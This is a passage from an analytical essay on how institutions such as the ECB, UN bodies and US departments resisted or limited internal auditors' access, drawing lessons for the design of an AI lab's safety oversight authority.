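Management can accept an access clause in full and still argue that it doesn't cover the unit investigators want to examine. Management usually argues that the unit is independent or that its work is too specialised for auditors to judge. The European Central Bank (ECB) made the first argument against OLAF and lost in court in 2003. A UN commission that compensated victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait used the second against OIOS and mostly succeeded.

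An AI lab's safety authority would probably face two objections to its access. The lab's security team could claim that outsiders endanger its work, and an expert panel that decides whether a model is safe to release could object to auditors second-guessing its judgment.

### The European Central Bank's own system

The ECB runs monetary policy for the euro. The EU treaty forbids it to take instructions from governments or other EU institutions, so that politicians can't, for instance, press it to cut interest rates before an election.

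When EU legislators gave OLAF its powers in May 1999, the ECB maintained that they didn't apply to it. That October its Governing Council adopted its own anti-fraud rules, which the European Court of Justice later examined in detail in *Judgment of the Court of 10 July 2003* (2003). The rules assigned fraud investigations to the bank's internal audit directorate and created a committee of three outsiders to monitor the directorate. Staff had to report fraud to one or the other. The rules left out OLAF's investigative powers, and the only contact they provided for was between the new committee and OLAF's Supervisory Committee.

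The committee's members could not take instructions from the ECB, and they could inform national prosecutors if they found reasonable evidence of a crime. The Court noted that the ECB had modelled much of the system on OLAF's rules. But the Governing Council appointed the committee, and the audit directorate answered to the ECB's President.

In January 2000 the Commission asked the Court to annul the ECB's rules. The Netherlands, the European Parliament and the Council joined the case on the Commission's side. The case was about the rules themselves, not a particular investigation that the bank had blocked.

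### The words that brought the bank in

The 1999 regulation let OLAF investigate inside any institution, body, office or agency "established by, or on the basis of, the Treaties". The ECB called this wording imprecise. It argued that the regulation rested on a treaty article about the financial interests of the European Community (the part of the EU that made most of its laws at the time). It concluded that the regulation should cover only bodies that spend the Community's money. The ECB has its own budget, funded by national central banks and its own income.

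The Court rejected this in a few lines. The regulation covered bodies established by the treaty, and the treaty had established the ECB. The regulation did not distinguish bodies with their own resources from the rest, and its preamble referred to "all" of them.

The wording worked because it depends on how a body was created, which is harder to dispute than its function or funding. If the legislators had written "bodies financed from the Community budget" or "administrative bodies", the ECB would have had a decent case. The word "all" also counted for more here than it did for the American inspector general in 2015, probably because the question was whom the law covered, not whether it overrode another law.

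The ECB then argued that if the regulation did cover it, the regulation was unlawful. The Commission objected that the bank had missed the two-month deadline for challenging it, but the Court allowed the bank to raise the point as a defence. The bank first argued that "financial interests of the Community" meant the Community budget, and that its only contribution to that budget was the tax on its staff's salaries, which came to less than 3% of the bank's own budget. The Court replied that the treaty used the word "budget" in the neighbouring articles and the wider phrase "financial interests" only in this one. It added that the Community had a financial interest in the ECB's resources because the bank held them under the treaty and for the Community's purposes.

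Legislators have since written this result into the law. The current EU regulation defines the EU's financial interests to include the budgets of its institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, and the budgets they manage.

### Independence to do what?

The ECB mainly argued that its independence under the treaty covered all of its powers, including the power to organise its own staff and fight fraud internally. OLAF was a Commission department, with a Commission budget and staff who depended on the Commission for promotion. The bank said that even the threat of an investigation could put pressure on the people who set interest rates. It conceded that the chance of this was "extremely small", but argued that financial markets are nervous and even the appearance of influence could do damage.

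The European Court of Justice read the treaty more narrowly. The article on independence protects the ECB from political pressure when it carries out its "tasks", but does not exempt it from EU law. The Commission, Parliament and the Court itself have comparable guarantees of independence, and they were all subject to the regulation. The ECB needed to explain how a fraud investigation could stop it from doing its job independently, and the judges found that it hadn't.

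The Court briskly dismissed the bank's worry about the markets. It reasoned that if some traders were alarmed, they had misunderstood OLAF's powers and safeguards, and that such a misunderstanding couldn't make the regulation unlawful. The bank's worry had some basis, because markets do react to misunderstandings. But almost any organisation that depends on public confidence could make the same argument, and accepting it would exempt the bodies in which fraud would do the most harm.

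The limits on OLAF's powers helped it win. The judges noted that OLAF needs a suspicion to investigate, that its investigators need written authority and that the Commission can't give it instructions. They also contrasted its investigations with routine financial control. The judgment is therefore a less helpful precedent for an AI lab's safety authority, which would need to inspect without any suspicion. A unit could argue that permanent scrutiny interferes with its independence in a way that an occasional fraud case doesn't. I think the authority should still win that argument, but it would need to rely on the functional reading of independence because it would have no suspicion requirement to cite.

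Finally, the ECB argued that the measure broke the proportionality rule, which bars EU measures from going further than necessary. It already had external auditors, its own internal auditors, and the EU's Court of Auditors to examine the efficiency of its management. The Court of Justice held that legislators were entitled to prefer one independent, specialised office to separate systems that each body designed for itself. It applied a lenient standard, under which it would intervene only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate".

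The bank's most practical objection was confidentiality. It claimed that to protect information such as interest-rate decisions, operations to influence exchange rates and the technical details of banknotes, it would have to exclude all its basic tasks from OLAF's investigations. That would leave OLAF with very little to do. The judges agreed that some of this information must stay confidential but did not accept that this could justify withholding most of the bank's documents. OLAF was also bound by professional secrecy, and the bank could deal with specific problems in its implementing decision if it could prove that each restriction was necessary.

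Finally, the bank claimed that its rules strengthened its own controls and could exist alongside OLAF's. That argument might have worked if the rules had mentioned OLAF's powers, but the preamble emphasized the bank's separate finances and independence, and staff had no duty to cooperate with OLAF. The Court concluded that the ECB had tried to give its own auditors a monopoly, and it annulled the rules on 10 July 2003. Goebel, a law professor, saw the case as an example of the influence of Francis Jacobs, the Advocate General who advised the judges (Goebel (2005), in *Court of Justice Oversight Over the European Central Bank*). The judgment cites Jacobs's opinion repeatedly, including on independence.

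### The European Investment Bank

The European Investment Bank (EIB), which lends money for projects that further EU policy, had done much the same. Its Management Committee adopted a decision on cooperation with OLAF on 10 November 1999, and the Commission sued over it on 19 January 2000, five days after suing the ECB (European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 10. 7. 2003 — Case C-15/00* (2003)).

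The European Court of Justice decided the ECB and EIB cases on the same day, with the same result. According to its press release, *The Court annuls decisions of the European Central Bank (ECB)* (2003), both banks had reserved fraud investigations for their own departments. The treaty had established both banks, and neither had shown how OLAF's powers affected its ability to work independently. The result was less surprising for the EIB, because the Court had held in two older judgments, which the Commission cited in the ECB case, that the EIB's autonomy did not exempt it from every rule of Community law.

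Three weeks after losing the case, the ECB stressed that it and the Commission had always fully agreed on the need to fight fraud (European Central Bank's *Judgement of the European Court of Justice on OLAF case* (2003)). In June 2004, almost five years after making its own rules, the bank adopted a decision on the terms for OLAF's investigations there, as the regulation required (European Central Bank (2004)).

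### How much an implementing decision can take back

After the judgment, the institutions could legitimately shape OLAF's access only through their implementing decisions. Article 4(1) requires OLAF to follow both the regulation and the implementing decision of the institution it is investigating. The Court held that every institution, body, office and agency must adopt such a decision. It rejected the ECB's argument that adoption was optional, and held that the lack of a deadline, which the ECB had also cited, didn't excuse a refusal.

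Parliament, the Council and the Commission had tried to keep these decisions uniform. In an agreement of May 1999 they adopted a model text and promised to depart from it only where their own requirements made this "a technical necessity". They invited the other bodies to join. This was sensible, but joining was voluntary, so the agreement mattered most for bodies that were cooperative anyway. It also did not prevent disputes on other grounds. Parliament had signed it, but in 2011 still refused to let OLAF search its members' offices.

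The wording has changed a good deal since the ECB case. The table compares the text the Court applied with the text now in force.

| Part of Article 4 | 1999 regulation | Current regulation |
|---|---|---|
| When the access right applies | "Provided that" OLAF complies with Article 4(1), which includes the implementing decision | In the course of internal investigations |
| What OLAF may see | "Any information" the institution holds | "Any relevant information and data", relating to the matter under investigation |
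| What an implementing decision must contain | A duty to cooperate; procedures for OLAF's staff; guarantees for people under investigation | A duty to cooperate that also keeps the investigation confidential |
| Private devices used for work | Not mentioned in the access right | Open to inspection under conditions the institution sets |

Some of these changes favour OLAF. In 1999 an institution could argue that the right of access didn't exist until OLAF had satisfied the institution's own conditions. That argument is harder to make now that the words "provided that" have been removed. Institutions also don't have to write as much themselves.

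But OLAF's right of access, which used to cover "any information", now has a relevance test. Officials can therefore object that the information requested is irrelevant, an objection the ECB didn't have. The list of what an implementing decision must contain still begins with "in particular", so an institution can add other rules.

Legislators were slow to revise the law. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the application of Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013* (2017) reports that a 2003 evaluation had already found that OLAF needed memoranda of understanding with the institutions and more standard ways of working with them. The Commission proposed changes in 2004, 2006 and 2011, but the new regulation came only in 2013. The 2017 evaluation examined whether the law needed amending again, and the next amendments came in 2020.

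Those amendments also defined a "member of an institution" to include members of the ECB's Governing Council, along with commissioners, judges, members of Parliament and national ministers in the Council. A central banker can therefore hardly claim to be too senior for the regulation. However, the definition covers only the duties they perform in that capacity, so a national central bank governor who sits on the Governing Council is covered for work at the ECB but not for work at the national bank.

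An institution could not openly narrow OLAF's access very far today. The regulation outranks an implementing decision, and the institution has to prove that a restriction is necessary and can't use one to close off most of its files. A court would probably uphold a decision that kept next month's interest-rate papers from OLAF, but would probably strike down one that exempted the whole monetary policy department. The larger risk is a modest restriction that nobody challenges. The regulation gives OLAF's Director-General an express right to sue the Commission, but no equivalent right to sue other institutions. The Commission had to bring the case against the ECB, and it may not want to spend three and a half years in court over one paragraph of a decision.

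A future revision could reduce the problem by adding two sentences, one stating that the regulation prevails over any implementing decision and another setting default terms for institutions that haven't adopted such a decision.

### Separately administered organs at the UN

The UN has a similar problem with its funds and programmes, such as the UN Environment Programme and the refugee agency. They belong to the organisation but have their own management and often their own money. OIOS's mandate covers these "separately administered organs", but paragraph 6 of the United Nations bulletin requires it to "take into account, as appropriate," their rules when it works in them. The UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, are outside OIOS's authority.

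On paper, the organs have less room than EU institutions to claim an exemption. A duty to take a rule into account is weaker than a duty to follow it, and "as appropriate" leaves OIOS some discretion to disregard the rule. The organs also cannot write terms for OIOS's investigations.

In practice, the UN's funds and programmes had a more effective way to resist OIOS, because they controlled the money. According to GAO's *United Nations* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, OIOS had to get permission from the managers of funds and programmes before examining them, and negotiate its payment with them. If they refused to pay, OIOS often couldn't do the work. The bulletin let OIOS act without prior clearance, but it also let OIOS depend on money from outside the UN's regular budget, which made up 63% of OIOS's budget by 2006-2007.

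The best-known result was in the Oil-for-Food Programme, under which Iraq sold oil to buy humanitarian goods. In May 2001 the UN office in charge of the programme refused OIOS's request for two resident investigators for Iraq. Investigators later found that billions of dollars had been misused. No one can know how much the two would have found, but the managers of a high-risk programme shouldn't have been able to refuse them.

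Limited funding also restricted audits at some units, without their managers having to claim that the access clause didn't apply to them. The UN University normally paid only for auditors' travel, so OIOS carried out no audits there in 2007. The environment programme funded one auditor to cover a budget of about $300 million, plus a set of environmental agreements with budgets of around $600 million (OIOS's *Report on the activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2007)).

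### The Compensation Commission

The UN Compensation Commission did make a legal argument. The Security Council created it in 1991 to use a share of Iraq's oil revenue to pay for losses from Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait. Panels of outside experts, called commissioners, reviewed the compensation claims and recommended awards, and a Governing Council of diplomats from the same countries as the Security Council made the decisions. By May 2004 the Commission had resolved 2.6 million claims and awarded about $48 billion, according to the UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors to the Security Council* (2005). The Board is the UN's external auditor, and OIOS is its internal one.

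OIOS had one auditor for all this. At first the audits covered administrative matters such as consultants' contracts. From 2000 they moved on to the claims, which led to a dispute over whether auditors could question the panels' conclusions. In October 2002 the Compensation Commission asked the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, which advises the Secretariat, for an opinion.

The lawyers answered on 27 November. They had concluded in 1992 that the Compensation Commission was not a court, at least for the most part, and they didn't withdraw this. But they now considered the panels' work "sufficiently judicial in character" to put three things beyond the scope of internal audit:

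- how the panels identified and applied the law
- how they organised their work
- whether they had enough evidence, including its relevance and weight

The same applied to the substantive help that UN staff gave the panels on these matters. Once a panel had decided that a loss deserved compensation, auditors could still check whether it had calculated the award correctly. The lawyers didn't think it mattered that the panels only made recommendations.

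The legal opinion left the auditors free to read every file. In an agreement of June 2003, the Compensation Commission gave them "full and unhindered access to all UNCC files and documents", and the Board confirmed that they received it. OIOS also agreed to "take into consideration" the opinion. The Compensation Commission read this as acceptance of the opinion's limits, but OIOS disagreed. When the auditors criticised a panel's reasoning in their reports, the Compensation Commission replied that the matter was "not amenable to audit".

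The Board's report includes a list of these exchanges. The table gives some of them.

| What OIOS questioned | Possible overpayment | The Compensation Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the evidence for a claim | $43.9 million | The panel had made the adjustments it thought right; not open to audit |
| Whether some back pay qualified for compensation | $41.1 million | Not open to audit |
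| Six prices used to value a loss | $17.6 million | The prices weren't in the panel's sample; not open to audit |
| The exchange rate for a contract | $98,000 | The panel had chosen the rate; not open to audit |
| The cost figure behind an award | $4.2 million | A calculation error; the award would fall by $1.7 million |

The Compensation Commission treated the exchange rate, the smallest item, as a legal decision because the panel had relied on the original text of the contract instead of the English version. Most people would call the rate part of the calculation, which the opinion left open to audit. Nearly any number in a claim depends on a choice of this kind, so the same argument could be used to exempt nearly any number from audit.

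OIOS examined planned awards of $2.2 billion. The Compensation Commission corrected errors worth $3.35 million and declined to act on a recommendation to reconsider another $657 million. That $657 million may have been justified, since some of OIOS's objections look like honest differences over method and several of the Commission's answers are convincing on their own terms. But nobody outside the process ever decided who was right on each objection.

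### Whether the panels deserved protection

The Compensation Commission's argument had merit. Its commissioners were experienced specialists, some with 30 or 40 years in their fields, and it doubted that OIOS had the expertise to judge them. If auditors could reopen every finding, they would also be acting as a court of appeal, a role nobody had given them. Most legal systems, for good reasons, don't let auditors decide whether a judge weighed the evidence properly.

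However, those systems usually allow appeals, and the Compensation Commission did not. Its Governing Council corrected clerical and arithmetical mistakes after an award but did not rehear claims. Excluding the internal auditor therefore removed one of the few outside checks on the quality of the evidence.

The UN Board of Auditors also showed that auditors could examine evidence without taking over the panels' work. It reviewed about 40 claims and concluded that the panels had generally followed the rules, but noted that a few multi-million-dollar awards rested on evidence a traditional arbitration might not have accepted. One file contained a 1999 customs declaration for a loss that had supposedly occurred a decade earlier. In another, the panel had compensated a luxury shop in full for a burglary based on one employee's statement. Such comments don't overturn an award, but the people who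 approve later awards can learn from them what to check.

A better rule would have let auditors examine and report on everything, while the panels and the Governing Council still decided each award. OIOS could only make recommendations in any case.

### How the dispute ended

The dispute also involved funding for audit staff. The UN approved a post for a second auditor in July 2000, but the Compensation Commission used it for a legal officer and didn't tell OIOS that the post existed. The Commission's Governing Council later held up the appointment. OIOS was told this was because one member wanted OIOS to show first that it would respect the legal opinion.

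In December 2004 the General Assembly called for internal oversight of the entire claims process, but the Compensation Commission told the Board the following year that it would continue to follow the 2002 opinion (UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors on the implementation of its recommendations* (2005)). The Commission may have been confident in doing so because the Security Council, not the Assembly, had created it. The second auditor arrived in mid-2005, as the panels were finishing the last claims.

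In June 2005 the Governing Council corrected three calculation errors in one group of claims, took note of OIOS's audit report and asked for no further action. Two years later it declined to pay for any internal audit in the second half of 2007, although more than $30 billion in awards was still unpaid.

### Why the weaker claim won

On paper, the ECB had a much stronger case for an exemption than the Compensation Commission, because a treaty article guaranteed the ECB's independence. The Compensation Commission had no such guarantee, and the Board remarked that the Commission had cited no treaty and no explicit decision of the General Assembly or Security Council that excluded auditors. The wording on coverage doesn't explain the difference between the two cases either, because "separately administered organs" is as clear as "established by the Treaties", and the Compensation Commission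 accepted that OIOS had authority over it.

The obvious difference between the two cases is who decided them. The ECB had to persuade judges who worked for neither side, while the Compensation Commission needed only an opinion from the UN's own lawyers, much as the FBI needed only one from government lawyers in 2015. I wouldn't assume the UN lawyers were biased, since OIOS belonged to the same Secretariat. But OIOS had no court to appeal to, so the lawyers' opinion had the effect of a judgment even though it was formally only advice. The European Commission could sue on OLAF's behalf, whereas the UN's external auditors, who sided with OIOS, could only make recommendations.

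The Court also made the ECB prove that it needed any restriction. The UN lawyers instead exempted whole categories of work, and the Compensation Commission decided for itself which objections fell into them. The Commission never had to show that an auditor's question about a particular claim would do harm.

The bulletin's wording made this easier. Paragraph 3 forbids anyone to stop OIOS from acting "within the purview of its mandate", so a lawyer who reads the mandate narrowly doesn't break the rule. Paragraph 4 gives OIOS the right to see records and obtain explanations, but neither paragraph expressly lets it assess expert or legal judgments. OIOS could reply that paragraph 2 lets it take any action it considers necessary for its audits, and this seems to me the better reading. But there was no outside judge to settle the question, so OIOS could only argue its case to the lawyers who had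 already disagreed.

The last difference is how much each body claimed. The ECB claimed a complete exemption, which was easy to describe and annul. If it had adopted an implementing decision in 1999 that protected only its most sensitive papers, it might have avoided court. The Compensation Commission opened its files and contested only what the auditors could do with them. This second kind of claim is probably more dangerous in the case of an AI lab. A release panel could give the safety authority every test result and still insist that only the panel could judge whether the results were good enough.

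## Powers reserved to management to refuse or stop an inquiry

The UN Compensation Commission had no legal power to stop an audit, so it argued that its work lay outside the auditors' mandate. By contrast, Congress gave the heads of some American departments a management veto, a power to limit an inspector general's access or end an inquiry.

Section 403(a) of Title 5 forbids agency heads to prevent or prohibit an inspector general's audit, investigation or subpoena, but Congress made exceptions for a few departments that handle a lot of secret material. One argument for these exceptions is that management will sometimes refuse anyway, and it's better if the refusal is in writing, with reasons, where Congress can see it.

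### The Homeland Security veto

Section 417, the U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Homeland Security*, puts the department's inspector general under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" for some inquiries. It applies when an audit, investigation or subpoena requires access to sensitive information on any of six subjects:

- intelligence, counterintelligence or counterterrorism
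- ongoing criminal investigations or proceedings
- undercover operations
- the identity of confidential sources, including protected witnesses
- matters whose disclosure would, in the Secretary's judgment, seriously threaten people or property under Secret Service protection
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

On these subjects, the Secretary may also prohibit the inspector general from carrying out or completing the inquiry, seeing the information or issuing the subpoena. The Secretary must first determine that the prohibition is necessary to prevent disclosure of the information, to preserve national security, or to prevent "a significant impairment to the interests of the United States".

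A Secretary can use this power only after the inspector general has decided to act, so it can't be used to ban a whole class of inquiries in advance. Within seven days of using it, the Secretary must give the inspector general written reasons. The inspector general then has 30 days to send a copy to the leaders of both chambers of Congress and the appropriate committees, along with a response stating whether he or she agrees. Congress should therefore hear of a veto within 37 days. The veto doesn't limit what Congress may demand from the department.

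The procedure is good, but the grounds are loose. Congress didn't define "disclosure". If showing a file to the inspector general counts, then the first ground applies whenever one of the six subjects comes up, and it sets no further limit. Disclosure to outsiders is the more sensible reading, since inspectors general must already keep legally protected information secret. But the Secretary makes the determination, and the section provides no appeal.

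The second subject is also very broad for a department whose agencies conduct criminal investigations every day. Read literally, it might include the inspector general's own criminal investigation of a department official.

### Defense, Justice and Treasury

Three other departments have similar provisions.

| Department | Section of Title 5 | Subjects the veto covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 408 | Operational plans; intelligence and counterintelligence; other defence units' criminal investigations related to national security; other serious threats to national security |
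| Treasury | 412 | Criminal cases; undercover operations; confidential sources; policy discussions or documents that could sway markets; intelligence and counterintelligence; other serious threats to national security or protected people |
| Justice | 413 (formerly 8E) | Civil and criminal cases; undercover operations; confidential sources; intelligence and counterintelligence; other serious threats to national security |

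The Attorney General's list in the U.S. Code covers civil as well as criminal cases, which make up a large share of the Justice Department's work. The Treasury Secretary's power to prohibit an inquiry covers the most unusual subject, policy papers that could move markets, according to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Special Provisions Concerning the Department of the Treasury*. The European Central Bank made much the same argument about its interest-rate papers in 2003 and lost because it wanted to exclude most of its documents. Congress accepted the concern but required the Treasury Secretary to invoke the power one inquiry at a time.

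Section 418 bars inferences from the Defense, Justice or Treasury provisions about departments they don't name, so the Commerce Secretary, for instance, can't claim a similar power by analogy.

### Reminders and a list

Secretaries seem to have rarely used these powers. Mark Greenblatt, the former Interior Department inspector general, told NBC News for *DHS warned its independent watchdog that Noem can kill its investigations* (2026) that in his experience no federal agency had ever invoked the provision. There is more direct evidence for Homeland Security, where Cuffari told Congress in March 2026 that no Secretary had ever written to him to invoke it.

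By then the department had found a way to use section 417 without invoking it. Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat who had met Cuffari, wrote to Noem on 5 February that the department's general counsel had repeatedly reminded Cuffari's office that the section existed (Duckworth, 2026). At least one reminder was an e-mail, which she understood to be carefully worded to avoid an explicit threat.

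On 29 January the department went further and asked for a list of every active audit, inspection and criminal investigation. Duckworth attributed this request to the general counsel, while Cuffari attributed it to Noem, who he said was considering which inquiries to terminate. The general counsel's letter demanding more justification for access to databases followed on 30 January.

Duckworth objected that the six subjects gave a Secretary a wide choice of pretexts, and that an unprompted reminder would discourage investigators from taking on controversial cases. She suspected it already had, because Cuffari's office, which regularly investigated the Border Patrol's use of force, had been slow to open an investigation after agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a US citizen. She asked Noem to withdraw the request for a list, promise never to invoke section 417, and ask Congress to repeal or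 significantly limit it.

There is little evidence that the reminders worked. An office can be slow for many reasons, and Duckworth had been pressing Cuffari to investigate such incidents since October 2025. On the day of her letter, his office announced a review of immigration enforcement, including detention conditions and safeguards against arresting citizens. This suggests that it hadn't given up on controversial subjects, though a policy review threatens individual officials less than an investigation of a shooting does.

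Tricia McLaughlin, an assistant secretary at the department, answered that the law had existed for decades and that Democrats could change it in Congress if they disliked it. This is a fair defence of the veto, but a weak defence of the list, because section 417 doesn't mention one and covers only inquiries that require sensitive information on the six subjects. The request covered every audit, even one of office leases, which would normally have nothing to do with those subjects.

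A manager who can veto inquiries can claim a right to know what the investigators are working on, even when they are investigating the manager's closest colleagues, because a manager can't stop an inquiry without knowing that it exists. This would have been a better argument for the department to make, but it is also a reason not to grant the veto. Greenblatt told NBC News that inspectors general routinely tell agency leaders about audits, but that giving a Cabinet secretary a list of criminal investigations is "not normal".

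It isn't publicly clear whether Cuffari supplied the list before Noem left the department that March.

### How UN managers stopped work without a veto

The UN bulletin gives managers no veto. Under paragraph 3, nobody may prohibit OIOS from carrying out any action within its mandate, and the bulletin exempts no subject. On paper this is a much stronger position than Cuffari's, but UN managers could often stop OIOS's work by not funding it or by not answering.

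The best evidence comes from the inquiry into the Oil-for-Food Programme that Paul Volcker led from 2004. According to its *Interim Report* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005), OIOS had two audit posts for the programme and related bodies in 1996-1997 and six by 2002-2003, and relied on the managers to fund them. Under the UN's standard for peacekeeping missions, one auditor for every $100 million spent, OIOS would have needed more than 160 auditors at the programme's peak.

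In August 2000 Dileep Nair, the head of OIOS, proposed an assessment of the programme's risks. His office engaged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to help, for about $70,000. In May 2001 Benon Sevan, who ran the programme, declined to approve the expense because the programme might not continue. Around the same time, Sevan's office moved to new premises, which added more than $3 million to its costs that year. OIOS dropped the assessment of Sevan's office because it couldn't do one properly without management's cooperation.

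Volcker and colleagues also concluded that Sevan had asked Iraq for oil allocations on behalf of a company while he ran the programme, which was a grave conflict of interest. Whatever his reason for refusing the money, he was the wrong person to decide how closely to examine the programme.

Nair also wanted to report on the programme directly to the Security Council, which had set it up. Sevan objected in writing in November 2000. OIOS repeated its intention at the end of the month, and Nair told the inquiry that the Deputy Secretary-General then telephoned him and rejected the idea. Nair dropped the plan. In practice this was a veto, made without written notice or a report to the member states.

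The managers weren't responsible for all of the gaps, however. The inquiry found only one case, at the Compensation Commission, in which anyone refused OIOS money for an audit post. (The two resident investigators whom Sevan's office turned down in 2001 were not auditors.) It found no sign that OIOS had ever complained to the programme's managers, the Secretary-General or the General Assembly about a general shortage of staff. OIOS's auditors had also assumed that the contracts for oil and humanitarian goods were outside their remit, because a Security Council committee helped approve them. The inquiry called this a mistake. Auditors who had examined the contracts could have uncovered the kickbacks Iraq was collecting.

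OIOS also made little use of its best protection, the duty to list refusals in its annual report. Its reports from 1997 to 2003 mentioned no lack of cooperation and no limits on its resources or scope, except for the dispute with the Compensation Commission. Nair explained that he had limited opportunities to report and that member states had seemed uninterested. In those years he received only one question about the programme, from Iraq. Sevan complained about what OIOS did disclose, and the inquiry thought difficult negotiations with him had probably made the reports less candid.

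The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) still had a funding problem after the programme ended. Its *Proposals for strengthening the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2006) called funding the main obstacle to the office's independence, partly because the Department of Management, which OIOS oversees, reviewed its budget. But OIOS admitted that it couldn't point to any cut that management had made to restrict its work. There may have been none, but such a cut would be hard to prove, because a manager who says there is no money doesn't have to give any other reason.

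### The Secretary-General's silence

Inga-Britt Ahlenius succeeded Nair in 2005. When she left in July 2010, she sent Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon a fifty-page account of her time in office, *End of Assignment Report*. The report is angry and gives only her side, but she supports the main complaints with dates and quotations from letters.

The clearest access problem concerned Ban's own office. OIOS was assessing the office's risks, as it had done for other departments, and wanted to interview Ban, his deputy, his chief of staff and the deputy chief of staff. OIOS's right of access to people plainly covered all four. As far as her account shows, none of them refused, but none made time despite several reminders, so OIOS decided to finish the assessment without them.

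Ahlenius also wrote that senior officials used their authority to delay investigations in ways that junior staff could not. She described four recent investigations of senior people. None led to a charge of misconduct, and two of the four people resigned.

Ahlenius's longest complaint was about staffing. The post of head of investigations fell vacant in 2007, and by her count she asked Ban nine times to approve her candidate. She argued that a 1995 instruction let her choose her own staff. A review group of senior managers, whom OIOS oversaw, wanted a shortlist of three with at least one woman on it. This was a reasonable request from an employer, but Ahlenius replied that the rule came into force only after her first submission and didn't apply to OIOS. Ban's deputy wrote that Ban respected the office's independence, but that its head still worked under him on delegated authority. According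 to Ahlenius, Ban's office stopped replying after late 2009. The post was still vacant when she left.

The OIOS investigations division had no permanent head for almost three years. A division in that position will probably ask for less, even though a vacancy isn't a denial of records and nobody ordered OIOS to drop a case. In 2007, Ban's advisers had also proposed bringing investigations under the Secretary-General's authority, but the General Assembly didn't agree and reaffirmed that they belonged in OIOS. Member states could block that proposal because it was in writing. The failure to appoint a head was harder to block, although an independent audit committee reported the vacancy to the Assembly and urged Ban to fill it.

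### OLAF decides for itself

At OLAF, the Director-General can open a case on his or her own initiative and may not take instructions from any government or institution. An EU institution can ask OLAF to investigate, but the regulation gives it no power to forbid or stop an investigation. While OLAF is considering or conducting an internal investigation, the institution may not open its own into the same facts unless OLAF agrees.

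OLAF must in principle stay out if the European Public Prosecutor's Office is already investigating the same facts, though it can support the prosecutors at their request. This protects the criminal case without letting the institution under investigation decide whether OLAF can proceed. That is better than section 417, which lets the head of the department decide whether an inquiry would endanger one of the department's own criminal cases.

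Institutions without a veto have still refused access. The European Parliament had no veto when it kept OLAF out of its members' offices in 2011, but its President had to give a legal reason, which OLAF could answer in public.

### Whether a written veto is safer than none

The UN cases are the best argument for a formal veto. Nair got a telephone call and Ahlenius got no answer. If the rules had required a signed refusal with reasons, both could have shown it to the member states. A named official would also have had to defend the decision, and might have reconsidered it.

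The Department of Homeland Security turned down or obstructed eleven requests without using the Secretary's veto, even though she had one that she could exercise in writing, with reasons and a report to Congress. Some of those requests, such as the ones for the counterintelligence database, concerned subjects that section 417 covers. Secretary Noem could have signed a notice, but she would then have had to explain herself to Congress, which an informal refusal did not require.

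The obstruction also stayed hidden for longer than a formal veto could have. Cuffari's list reached Congress about five months after the department revoked the first log-in, whereas Congress would have had to be told of a formal veto within 37 days. Cuffari also noted that the budget provisions under which he reported obstruction were technically no longer in effect and that he was writing because he felt obliged to, so a less stubborn inspector general might not have reported it at all.

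Government Executive reported that Senator Thom Tillis eventually threatened to obstruct the Senate's legislative work until officials answered his questions about oversight.

A veto can also do harm even if nobody uses it. A Secretary must notify Congress when exercising the power, but not when an e-mail merely mentions section 417. Congress heard about the reminders because Cuffari met a senator. Earlier Secretaries may have avoided using the power because they didn't want to report it, which would mean the notice requirement worked as intended. They may equally have had no reason to use it.

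The useful parts of section 417 are the signature, the reasons, the deadline and the report to Congress. A legislature could require all four for any refusal without giving management a right to refuse. Volcker and colleagues similarly recommended that any restriction on the UN auditors' scope go to a supervisory body immediately, even if the auditors had accepted it.

In the remaining cases, access itself could do serious damage, for instance by exposing an undercover officer. That risk justifies withholding or delaying particular information, but rarely justifies ending a whole inquiry. Someone outside the department could make the decision, as the Attorney General does when other departments' inspectors general ask for grand jury material. The wording matters even more for an AI lab, because a director could plausibly describe a powerful model's weights, its training logs and the results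 of its most dangerous tests as matters of national security. A veto copied from section 417 would then cover most of what a safety authority needs to see.

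## What an office can do after a refusal

Whether a refusal comes as a signed veto or an unanswered e-mail, the office in every system first complains to someone more senior in the same organisation. The systems differ in what happens if that person backs the refusal.

| Office | First step | Next step | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | Report the refusal to the agency head | Tell Congress | Congress holds hearings, attaches conditions to money or changes the law |
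| US Government Accountability Office | Write to the agency head, who has 20 days to answer | Report to the President and Congress | Sue in federal court |
| OIOS | Demand compliance from the programme manager | Raise it with the Secretary-General | Record it in the annual report to member states |
| OLAF | Invoke the duty to assist | Recommend discipline; inform the Supervisory Committee | The Director-General sues the Commission, or the Commission sues another institution |

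### Why an inspector general can't readily sue

An inspector general can take a private contractor to court for ignoring a subpoena. To get records from a federal agency, the inspector general must use "procedures other than subpoenas" under section 406, so there is no subpoena for a judge to enforce. The section grants the right to records but doesn't authorise the inspector general to sue for them.

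An inspector general who wants to sue the agency faces two further obstacles. First, the Justice Department by law conducts most of the federal government's litigation, and it would normally represent the agency in a dispute over records. Inspectors general employ their own lawyers, but those lawyers have no general authority to take the agency to court. Second, the Constitution limits federal courts to disputes between opposing parties, and a court may find that an inspector general and an agency head don't qualify, because they belong to the same branch of government and the inspector general is under the agency head's general supervision.

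That last obstacle isn't absolute. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court heard a special prosecutor's demand for the President's tapes, although both men belonged to the executive branch. A regulation had expressly empowered the prosecutor to contest claims of privilege in court. Inspectors general have no such provision, although one would have been easy to write.

An Illinois case shows what can happen when an office can't go to court to enforce its subpoenas. Joseph Ferguson, Chicago's inspector general, was investigating how the city had awarded a contract to a former employee. Using his subpoena power under a city ordinance, he demanded documents from the city's law department, which withheld some of them as privileged. Ferguson hired a private lawyer and sued. In *Ferguson v. Patton* (2013), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the ordinance let him issue subpoenas but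 not hire a lawyer to enforce one against the city, whose legal work belonged to the law department. If he and the head of the law department couldn't agree, the mayor, to whom both answered, had to settle the dispute.

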